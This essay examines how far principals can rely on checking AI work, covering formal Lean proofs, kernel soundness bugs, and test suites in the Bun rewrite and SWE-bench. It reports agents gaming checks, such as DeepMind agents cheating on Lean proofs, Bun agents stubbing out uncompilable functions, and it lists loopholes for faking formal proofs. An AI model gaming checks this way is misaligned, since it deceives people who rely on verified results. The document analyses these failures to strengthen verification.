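The law is about what AI systems can learn. A principal who wants to rely on their work must also consider how hard the check is to game, which Wei's list leaves out. Low noise is the closest item on the list, but noise is random, whereas an agent under heavy optimisation pressure will tend to find the particular places where the check is wrong. For example, Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson who sees the photos load can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely.

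Wei does not claim that checking is always easier. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, for much the same reason as when multiplying a matrix by a single column. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

In the diet example, however, proposing a diet is quick only because the proposer doesn't need to know that it is healthy. Proposing one that is known to be healthy would take the same years of study as checking it. Likewise, an essayist who checked every fact would have done most of the fact-checker's work. In these cases the agent hands over an unfinished result and leaves the slowest part to the principal.

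Preparation can make checking easier. Wei mentions answer keys for competition problems and sets of test cases for code. But somebody has to solve the problem to write the key, so the effort is worthwhile only when many answers will be checked against the same key.

### Halting programs and answers the principal may refuse

Two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, have argued for years about how far one can generalise from the easy cases. Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the intuition, drawn from computer science, that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The class of problems called NP consists, roughly, of those whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are slow to solve. Wentworth replies that this shows only that checking is easier than solving among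 problems that are easy to check, which is "rather a less impressive claim".

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

The example works because many answers are acceptable. When a job has exactly one right answer, as a matrix product does, a principal can always do the job herself and compare, so checking need not take much more work than doing. Comparing doesn't help with halting programs, because she can write one that halts and still not know whether the agent's does.

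Christiano answers that the person delegating the work doesn't have to accept whatever is delivered. If he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he got would, he would send it back and ask for another. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but he could ask for a taller one.

She can also ask for evidence. One commenter gives the example of a number that is the product of two primes. Making one is easy, but checking a large one means finding its factors, which can be extremely hard. A reader given only 3,127 has to search for divisors. If the factors 53 and 59 are supplied too, the reader only has to multiply them and check that both are prime.

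Christiano's rule allows more false fails in order to avoid false passes. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when the task is to write a program that halts, because many simple programs do. It could be a bad one in research, where the person checking may not be able to follow the best result available.

Wentworth objects that the rule covers only cases where the principal knows she is unsure. An agent working against her would look for answers that fool both her and her check, and she would see no reason to send those back. A wrong answer can also be accepted when no one is trying to deceive. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

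Kempe's proof also illustrates Christiano's other reply, because others could confirm the mistake once Heawood had pointed to it. Christiano argues that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but fairly easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. If necessary, the person making the claim can demonstrate it by breaking in. He looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly do harm, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out.

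This makes it easier for a second agent to help with checking, but it is not itself a check. Another commenter objected that a principal could keep fixing confirmed flaws and never learn that none were left. She would need a reason to believe that the critic finds the flaws that matter and reports them, since a silent critic may have found nothing or may not have looked hard enough.

Wentworth adds that if there were flaws nobody could recognise even when shown them, people would mostly not know about them, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano sensibly answers that one could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how common they are. Neither had such a count, and the contest entries are weak evidence of what would happen with a more capable opponent.

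### Flaws that buyers miss

Wentworth makes his other argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He predicts that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI, since they won't know what to pay attention to.

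A commenter replied that it is much easier to tell whether a chair is comfortable than to make one. Wentworth agreed that some properties are easy to check, but said they typically don't include everything that matters. A desk and screen can feel fine and still keep his neck at an angle that makes it sore hours later, and then he has to work out the cause.

Wentworth could measure one case, the portable air conditioner. A model with a single hose cools a room by blowing some of its air outdoors, which draws warm air in from outside. A second hose, which costs about $20, avoids this. Reviews gave little sign of the problem. The single-hose model he discusses in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* was rated 4.7 out of 5, and only 4 of its 104 reviews gave it one star. The official efficiency rating didn't reflect the problem well either. According to *Preregistration*, 80 per cent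 of the rating's weight went to conditions where it was only 3°F warmer outdoors than indoors.

Before the test, Wentworth predicted that a second hose would increase the temperature difference between outdoors and indoors by at least 50 per cent, and Christiano predicted 33 to 43 per cent. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports an increase of 10 per cent with the fan on low and 19 per cent with it on high, so both predictions were too high. But the room was 13°F cooler than outdoors with the air conditioner off, perhaps because of cool rooms next door. Compared with the indoor temperature when the air conditioner was off, the room was 2.6°F cooler with one hose and 5.1°F cooler with two, so the second hose about doubled the cooling.

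Wentworth rightly warns readers to be suspicious of this second analysis, because he chose it after seeing the data. It was also cooler outdoors during the test with the machine off. Subtracting 13.1°F from each temperature difference instead, to allow for that, gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, so the second hose improves cooling by about 60 per cent. Two hoses are probably much better, but a handful of runs in one room are not enough to show by how much.

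The experiment's own failure supports Wentworth more than the air conditioner does. Two careful people agreed in advance on a measurement that mostly did not measure what they cared about. They noticed this because they disagreed and had written down predictions, which ordinary buyers don't do.

How serious the flaw was is also debatable. One critic pointed out that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature on a hot day, and that shops sell two-hose machines for anyone who wants one. So the high rating was a false pass only if buyers wanted an efficient machine rather than just a cool room.

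### Easier than doing, and easy enough to rely on

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that he had confused the usual slogan, that checking is *easier than* doing, with the claim that checking is *easy*. His examples of household goods bear on the second claim. A buyer who can't spot the flaws in a keyboard would hardly do better by building one. Another commenter denied that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and gave hiring as something Christiano considers hard to judge.

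The first claim holds up well if the principal may refuse answers and demand evidence for them. It fails if she has to judge whatever she receives, as the halting programs show. Where the claim holds, delegation can save her effort.

How much work checking saves does not determine whether the person who delegated the task can rely on the result. Someone who checks the sum of two 900-digit numbers by carefully repeating the addition saves no work but can trust the answer. Judging an air conditioner is far easier than designing one, yet most of its buyers seem to have missed its main weakness.

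Much of the dispute is about how much harm one missed flaw would do. Wentworth observes that reviewing a scientific paper is easy only because reviewers needn't catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to do it if a missed mistake meant a death sentence. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either. He thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That is plausible where the principal can recover from what she misses and the agent has something to lose if she catches the fraud. But Wentworth has in mind AI systems that could kill everyone. With those, relying on the check would be a mistake if there were even one necessary property that nobody could check.

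Some failures don't help the principal check better next time. In another of Wentworth's examples, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, and the product works only if every part is right. When it fails at launch, the worker who made the backup yellow connector still doesn't know whether he did his job correctly, and finding out would be a large and expensive project.

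## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A mathematical proof, like Wentworth's hundred-part product, works only if every part is right. But a reader can check each step of a proof separately against the steps before it, and if every step holds, so does the theorem. People do this slowly and sometimes miss errors, as they did with Kempe's map-colouring proof. A proof assistant is a program that checks the steps for them, and the results described here use one called Lean.

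Someone first writes the claim as a formal statement, in a language that lets a computer check proofs. For example, "the sum of two even numbers is even" becomes "for all whole numbers a and b, if there is a k with a = 2k and an m with b = 2m, then there is a j with a + b = 2j." The proof has to supply a j, here k + m, and justify that 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m). The proof assistant Lean stores the proof as one long expression in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem it uses. A small program called the kernel confirms that each rule applies and works out what claim the expression proves. The kernel accepts the proof if that claim matches the formal statement, and rejects it if any step is asserted without justification.

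Only the kernel has to be reliable. Lean users have long relied on search programs to fill in tedious steps, and when one makes a mistake, the kernel rejects its output. The kernel checks a language model's proofs in the same way, so the principal doesn't need to know how the model found an argument or follow the argument herself. The length of a proof hardly matters. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a huge shared library of definitions and theorems, and Lean's test page *Checker "kiota"* shows one independent checker going through all of it in about 37 minutes.

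### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", with the speed somewhere growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can blow up. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model worked for 88 hours between 1 and 5 September. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to put the argument into Lean and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

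The written proof is 166 pages long, according to The Rundown AI. Specialists would need a long time to referee it, but Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check had already given mathematicians confidence in the result. Lean had almost eliminated what Catalini and colleagues call the feedback delay, in this case the wait to find out whether the proof was correct.

The kernel accepted the claim in the Lean file, but somebody still had to compare that claim with the prize problem. The official formulation contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. OpenAI established both C and D. The Next Web treats whether this counts as an open question, because OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it throughout. A reader can settle that question from the official wording, without reading the proof. Statements A and B, which say that solutions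 always stay smooth, assume that no force acts, while C and D say that there is a starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts.

OpenAI's side produced both the proof and its formal version, so outsiders check the statement by reading the published file. In other projects, someone else sets the statement before any agent starts work.

### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. To score, an AI system must prove a conjecture or its negation in Lean, which lets a computer check the proof. Tom Adamczewski works at the research group Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems.

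An open problem has no answer key, so a benchmark of open problems needs another way to check answers. Two earlier benchmarks used problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a particular graph or polynomial. Most open problems, though, ask for a proof of a general claim. Even when a problem fits the format, the object may not exist, and then no answer can pass. One benchmark's makers estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems are unsolvable. They also had to write a separate checking program for each problem, and in July 2026 they withdrew two problems because the programs would have missed correct solutions.

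A project called First Proof instead had thirty expert referees grade 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. They could judge exposition and novelty as well as correctness, and send a flawed proof back for revision, which a kernel can't do. But the organisers have to repeat this work for every new system they test.

Requiring a formal proof creates its own false fails. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget translating it into a formal proof, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib lacks. The model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would resolve a famous unsolved problem, which mathematicians might consider a conclusive answer.

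Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, limiting each attempt to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247 and disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218. Its remaining 66 attempts ended without an accepted proof. The other four models solved none of the conjectures.

A 3 per cent success rate, which would make most contractors useless, is less of a problem here because the only expense of a failed attempt is computing. No human referee has to read a manuscript to discover that it is wrong. At $300 an attempt, each solved problem costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom think might be modest for an important open problem.

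Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

### When the formal statement is wrong

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) gives a small, clear example of a false pass. The mathematician Terence Tao had asked contributors to a Lean project on prime numbers to prove an inequality, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, did so very quickly. The inequality contained the term n^(3/2), but Lean had treated 3 and 2 as whole numbers, and whole-number division drops the remainder. So 3/2 was 1, and n^(3/2) was n. For n = 100, the intended value is 1,000 and the value in Lean is 100.

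The proof was valid, but it proved a theorem nobody wanted. Tao mainly blames himself. An AI coding tool had translated the inequality from his written version, and the translation compiled and "looked" right, but he had not reviewed it carefully enough. After learning of the mistake from another contribution, he approved a corrected statement, which removed the old proof, and opened a new request for the result he had meant.

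Tao observes that a person formalising a claim would notice if it was suspiciously easy to prove, but an AI tool may not. He also expects that someone would have found the error anyway when they tried to use the inequality elsewhere in the project and it didn't fit. Later use can expose errors in intermediate steps this way, but not in the final theorem, because no later step depends on it. Tao accordingly says his reassurance holds only if people have stated the final theorems correctly.

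Translation can also go wrong because the original question was vague. Adamczewski and Bloom review an earlier experiment in which an agent attempted 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine belonged to seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously solved. One of the others, problem 741, asks about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that it contains. As one counts higher, that share may settle on a single value or keep swinging between a high value and a low one. The agent disproved the claim for sets whose share settles, and proved it with density read as the high value. The question is still open with density read as the low value, and Lean could not be used to determine which reading Erdős intended.

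For the 68 benchmark conjectures, Bloom made such choices himself and usually took the hardest reading. Fifty of the formal statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions, he chose the one that best represented the problem. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and he reviewed each of those against the original. The AI-written statements therefore got the closest scrutiny, which they needed most. The 50 from the library still depend heavily on how careful their contributors were.

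### Bugs in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean users can define new kinds of object out of old ones, and when a definition nested one kind inside another, the kernel built an auxiliary version that left out any parameter the definition never used. The kernel then didn't check the expression supplied for that parameter. An attacker could put a nonsensical expression there and derive a contradiction. Since every claim follows from a contradiction, the same trick would also have "proved" the Collatz conjecture. Lean's ordinary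 front end catches such expressions, so the attacker had to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of the repair. Kiran Gopinathan boiled the disproof down to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers posted a fix an hour later, and the corrected version, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), bears the same date. Its release note warns that the bug worked even against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers maintain for checking proofs from people or systems they don't trust.

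The disproof also passed an older version of nanoda, a second Lean checker that should have been a safeguard. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently in another programming language, and it didn't share the kernel's bug. But the older version had a different bug, which nanoda's maintainers had fixed only a week before the Lean report. In the spot that the kernel never inspected, the disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda would let through. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda.

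Multiplying the failure rates of two proof checkers doesn't give the chance that both will fail when an agent is searching for a file that fools both. The multiplication works only if the checkers fail randomly and independently, in which case two that each failed on one proof in a thousand would fail together on about one in a million. Lean is weaker in this respect than Freivalds' check, which uses new random choices on each run that an agent can't predict. Lean's kernel has public code and always gives the same verdict on the same file, so an agent that finds a flaw can exploit it until someone fixes it.

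AI systems are good at finding these holes. Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed it on 22 July; the bug did not affect Comparator. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. One also worked against nanoda. Another worked by pushing a counter past its maximum on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. All three required a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician or model would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident.

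A principal can recover from this kind of false pass because the proof is a file that anyone can run again after the kernel is repaired. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result six days before the September release, and a computer can recheck it on the repaired kernel without a panel of referees. Rerunning a proof does not catch a wrong statement, because the proof will pass on every version of the kernel.

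### Agents that look for a pass

Some agents try to pass the formal check without solving the problem. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 conjectures in Lean, and that roughly one in seven cheated after being told not to. The article doesn't describe the cheating. It cites the figure as a reason to use Lean, on the grounds that persuasive wording can't make a formal proof look correct.

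That is true of persuasion, but these agents were already working in Lean, and a careless setup can still be exploited in many other ways. An agent could use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a proof to be written later, and the file would still compile with a warning. It could declare the conjecture as an axiom and then cite the axiom as proof. It could change a definition on which the statement depends. For example, redefining "prime" as "equal to 2" would make many theorems in number theory easy to prove. Or it could prove a weaker theorem that looks similar and tamper with its own copy of the software to hide the difference.

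Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator to close these loopholes. It requires the agent's theorem statement, and every definition it depends on, to be identical to those in their own copy. It permits only Lean's three standard axioms. The agent works in one isolated environment. Only its Lean source goes to a second isolated environment, where Comparator compiles it and checks the whole proof with a clean kernel. The people running the benchmark then have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation around it, but not the agent.

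Examining the model's internals would add little to this. If the file passes and the statement is right, the theorem is true even if the agent spent most of its time trying to cheat. Good evidence that the agent was honest would not show that its proof was valid, because honest mathematicians publish mistakes. Knowing that an agent tends to cheat is still useful, because it gives the principal a reason to use Comparator rather than just compile the file. Using Comparator matters more if a developer has trained the model on the checker's verdict, since that training rewards any way of passing.

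### Reading the statement

The principal checks the statement instead of the proof, and the statement can be far shorter. *Sphere packing* is the problem of how densely equal balls can fill space. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) puts the Lean proofs for dimensions 8 and 24, by the AI system Gauss, at about 200,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 555 hours, or fourteen working weeks, to read them, and would probably still miss things. The theorem for dimension 8 fits in a sentence: no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 25.4 per cent of the space.

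Even a short statement can be hard to read correctly. Erdős's problem 1, which he traced back to 1931, concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. He conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, with the same fraction for all sets. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in one of Adamczewski and Bloom's additional attempts, which had larger budgets. If the formal version had said "for every such set there is a fraction that works" instead of "there is a fraction that works for every such set", it would have been trivially true, because one could pick a tiny fraction to suit each set. In Lean the two versions differ only in the order of a few symbols.

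An error could more easily go unnoticed in the Navier–Stokes case. Statement C asserts that no solution of a certain kind exists, so the file must define a solution. If that definition accidentally included a condition that no fluid could satisfy, the theorem would be true but worthless. The length of the written argument is some evidence against this, because by Tao's standard a suspiciously easy proof is the warning sign, and a trivial result shouldn't need 166 pages. But the dependable safeguard is for an expert to read the definitions.

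The effort needed to check the statement depends on how many unfamiliar definitions it uses, and hardly at all on how long the proof is. Most Erdős problems take little effort because they involve whole numbers, graphs and sets of points, which Mathlib's users have worked with for years. A reader can also test a definition by trying it on cases with known answers. For example, putting n = 100 into Tao's inequality would have exposed the mistake at once.

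This reading still takes expertise. A clinic manager could use the best theorem-proving system without knowing whether its formal version of statement C was correct. She would have to trust a mathematician about a few pages, which is much better than trusting one about the whole proof.

### Understanding, novelty and credit

OpenAI's models also proved a result on quantum parallel repetition, and a specialist's reaction shows how little a reader can learn from a computer-checked proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the manuscript elaborates on routine preliminaries, then introduces the crucial idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious. He acknowledges the Lean proof but says it "doesn't give me any understanding".

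In August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved, with the help of AI models, that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. Lean confirmed the proof, but Scientific American reports that, according to Buckmaster, the models' explanation in English was barely readable. The two had to start working out what the proof meant, one step at a time.

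Someone who reads only the certificate can miss part of the result. Problem 74 asks about infinite networks in which, for any n points, removing only a few links makes it possible to colour those points with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of removals grew with n. The formal disproof establishes only that three colours are always enough for some slow rate of growth. Adamczewski and Bloom read the proof and say that its argument appears to give a definite rate, about log n divided by log log n, which is a stronger result.

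How much this matters depends on why the principal wanted the theorem. An engineer who relies on it to show that an algorithm never fails may only need to know that it is true. Mathematicians usually also want ideas that they can use on the next problem, so for them a certified but unreadable proof leaves the work unfinished. Bloom has written informal explanations of GPT-6 Astra's solutions, restating the disproof of problem 1 in terms he found more natural, but he and Adamczewski call these placeholders until experts prepare proper papers.

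Experts are also needed to judge whether a proof contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. Bloom had earlier criticised people for measuring AI progress by the problems on his website, partly because many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to standard techniques. The kernel accepts those proofs just as it accepts the disproof of a conjecture that had stood since 1931. It also cannot determine whether two proofs are essentially the same. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 in six separate attempts, which on a first look seemed to Adamczewski and Bloom to contain three distinct arguments.

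The most bitter dispute has been over credit. After OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, Buckmaster publicly questioned whether the company had followed a direction it learned from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied this, saying neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. Scientific American (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs, and notes that the origins of an AI system's mathematical ideas are hard to trace. OpenAI later credited the two mathematicians for concurrent work on the Euler equations and offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement.

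Checking the Lean file could not settle that dispute, because the file would be the same whichever account were true. The relevant evidence is about how the proof was produced. Epoch AI has published transcripts for some of its own solved problems, which record the model's reasoning and the code it ran. A complete transcript of the Navier–Stokes run would show what material the agents were working with during those 88 hours, but not what the model had already learned in training.

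## Software accepted because it passes tests

Most programs have no theorem to prove, so their developers rely on tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. A passing test covers only that input, so the value of a test suite depends on which inputs it includes and where the expected outputs came from.

Developers often describe a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a clear warning, since much of the program is untested. High coverage doesn't show that the program is complete, because coverage counts only the lines the programmer wrote. The leap-year function that leaves out the rule about centuries needs only one line, so a single test for 2024 gives it full coverage. A principal would rather know how many of her requirements the tests cover, but no tool can count those unless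 somebody has listed them.

### The old program as the specification

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In Zig, programmers release memory by hand, and Bun kept leaking or crashing because some code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects most code with these errors.

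*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun from Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time under one engineer, and the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in how the project is seen.

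Nobody had ever written down everything Bun should do, so the old program served as the specification. The new program was supposed to do whatever the old one did with the same input. Bun's test suite recorded a large sample of that behaviour. The tests were in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they worked unchanged on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and after he had confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running.

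He did more than wait for the tests. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the resulting guide on 3 of the 1,448 files. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but released a piece of memory immediately after handing it to another library to close later.

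For most of the 11 days he read what the agents were producing and corrected their instructions. When he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. This passed the only check in place at that point, which was whether the code compiled. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. This was supervision of behaviour in Ouchi's sense, and it did not need interpretability.

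Speed also helped the check, because the original barely had time to change during the 11-day rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewrites by human teams usually overrun because the original keeps gaining features while the team copies it, so a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

### What 1.39 million comparisons missed

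By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Sumner says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an "assert" line runs in every version of the program. Rust leaves its counterpart, and any code inside it, out of the version users get. One such line contained the code that added a file to the list Bun uses to update web pages live while a developer edits them. In the version for users, Bun never added the file, so live updates broke for some projects.

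Another fault came from a placeholder block size of 64, which an agent had put in where the original used a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which is fewer than some real projects have. Hitting the limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied faithfully from the Zig code. Smaller faults included a crash on text files with a stray byte at the end and a menu that displayed the package "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

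The test suite contained none of these cases. But the old version of Bun was a complete reference, so faults were easy to settle once somebody reported them. Anyone who suspected a regression could run the old version on the same input and compare, so people rarely needed to argue about what Bun ought to do.

The old program was a less reliable guide to correct behavior where the new one improved on it. One test required Bun to refuse a settings file with tables nested 25,000 deep. The old version would have run out of space reading the file, so the best it could do was refuse cleanly. The new version needed less space and read the file, so it failed the test. This was a false fail, because the limit had no purpose beyond keeping the program from running out of space.

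Sumner did not release the rewrite as soon as it passed all its tests. He writes that on 14 May he was confident enough to commit to it but not yet to ship it. The team then ran 11 rounds of automated security review and tested Bun's parsers, which read files, on unusual inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June. As evidence of this, Willison (2026) found that his own copy contained the number of a Bun version not yet released to the public.

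The rewrite took 11 days to pass the tests, but the first stable release came 14 weeks after that, on 20 August. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the release dates that the project announced and missed, beginning with 7 July. The delay can't all be attributed to the rewrite, because the same release contained many new features.

Bun's own suite also covers only what its developers thought to test. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older, widely used program for running JavaScript that has its own tests. According to Bun's release notes (2026), the August version passed 403 of the 415 Node.js tests for web connections, but only 22 of 110 for the module that debugging tools use. A user who needed that module would have learned little from Bun's perfect score on its own tests.

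Neither suite measures how well the code is written. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had long thought poor code quality was Bun's main problem (*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, 2026). He is not neutral, since he and Sumner had drifted apart, but passing tests could not show he was wrong. A line-by-line translation keeps the original design's strengths and flaws. Sumner chose that method so that a team who knew the old code could maintain the new code. He had to ask for this in the porting guide because an unreadable program could have passed every test.

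### Patches that pass and still get turned down

The Bun team judged its own rewrite. The evidence about what tests miss is better for smaller jobs, because researchers have asked project maintainers whether they would accept the agents' work.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that AI companies long used to measure coding agents. Each task comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before a human fixed the problem, but it never sees the tests that check its fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, to show that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

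For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by AI agents. Maintainers are the developers who decide what goes into a project, and these four came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of SWE-bench's 12 projects. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

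The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent. To allow for this, METR divides the agents' merge rates by 0.68. The gap between the agents' test pass rate and their merge rate was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that about 58 per cent of the agents' attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment. METR summarises the result as roughly half of the passing patches not getting merged.

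Some patches that passed the tests did not fix the reported problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. Better test coverage would catch many of these. The maintainers rejected others for code quality, for example because a patch was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. More tests of the program's behaviour would not catch these problems, which concern how the code is written and the work it will cause later. The mix of failures also varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly changed, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards.

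Maintainers' strictness doesn't explain the whole gap. When METR counted as successful any passing patch that a maintainer rated at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable, the scores were still about half of what the tests gave. But the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, so METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. Some of the missing requirements could have been included in the prompt.

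The tests were more useful for half a million lines of Bun than for these patches, even though the human versions of the patches changed only about 17 lines on average. In a translation, the old program is right almost everywhere, so the new one can be checked against it. In a bug fix, the old program is wrong at the point being fixed and can serve as a reference only for the behaviour that should stay the same. The expected result of the fix has to come from somewhere else, usually from a few tests by the person who wrote the original fix.

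Later models pass nearly all the tests. Vals AI, which has since archived the benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 5 passed about 97 per cent of the 500 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 96. It is much less clear how many of those patches a maintainer would merge. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalyses METR's merge rates and finds that a flat line fits them better than a rising one. But the data cover only five models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they provide almost no evidence about the models of late 2026. METR itself calls its evidence on the trend weak.

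Snorkel AI (2026) reports a more recent figure from a different benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, which has a stricter standard called a "tasteful" solve. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met this standard on 33 tasks, or 34.7 per cent. The tasks are different, so the drop from 97 per cent can't all be attributed to the stricter standard. The three models succeeded on rather different tasks, with 55 solved to this standard by at least one model and only 13 by all three.

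### Tests that reject correct work

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4 per cent), mostly in the tests.

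In 49 of the tasks, code could pass the tests only if it matched details of one particular solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in a program. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the request, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test has run. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the request left out. For example, one original patch fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

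These tests worked well for their original purpose, which was to confirm that a solution their writers already had worked. They could safely rely on that solution's function names. This became a problem when others used the same tests to judge solutions the test writers had never seen. Bun's tests largely avoid this problem because they use Bun from outside, as a customer's program would, and don't depend on its internal structure.

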